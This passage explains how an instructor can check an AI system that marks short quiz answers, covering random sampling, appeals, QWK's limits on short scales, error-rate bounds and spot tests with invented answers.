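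Say the AI makes six marking errors, and in five of them it rejects a correct answer to question 7 because the answer uses a synonym missing from the key. The instructor adds the synonym, has the AI re-mark question 7 for everyone and checks a new random sample of the re-marked answers.

A random sample of twenty students is enough to find a common problem. If 30% of the class gave a correct answer that the key left out, the chance that the sample includes none of them is less than 0.1%. If only 3% gave it, the chance is 54%. Appeals can help with these rarer cases, because a student can compare an answer with the published key and point out the mistake. Instructors have to use the random sample to find wrong answers that got full marks, because students are unlikely to appeal those.

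QWK is less useful here because, as ETS notes, it tends to be lower on short scales, such as zero to two marks. A system might therefore miss the 0.70 threshold on a question it marks well. The share of wrong marks is easier to interpret. If the instructor checks 200 answers and finds no marking errors, the overall error rate is probably below about 1.5%. The rate for a single question could still be as high as 14% if only 20 of those answers were to that question.

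The instructor should still test the AI on a few invented answers that use the right keywords with the wrong reasoning, and on some correct answers in poor English. If the AI marks these correctly and the other errors are rare, the instructor can reasonably use its marks for a low-stakes quiz, with a person available to hear appeals. If a question asks students to explain or evaluate something, the key can't list every good answer, so the instructor should mark that question personally.
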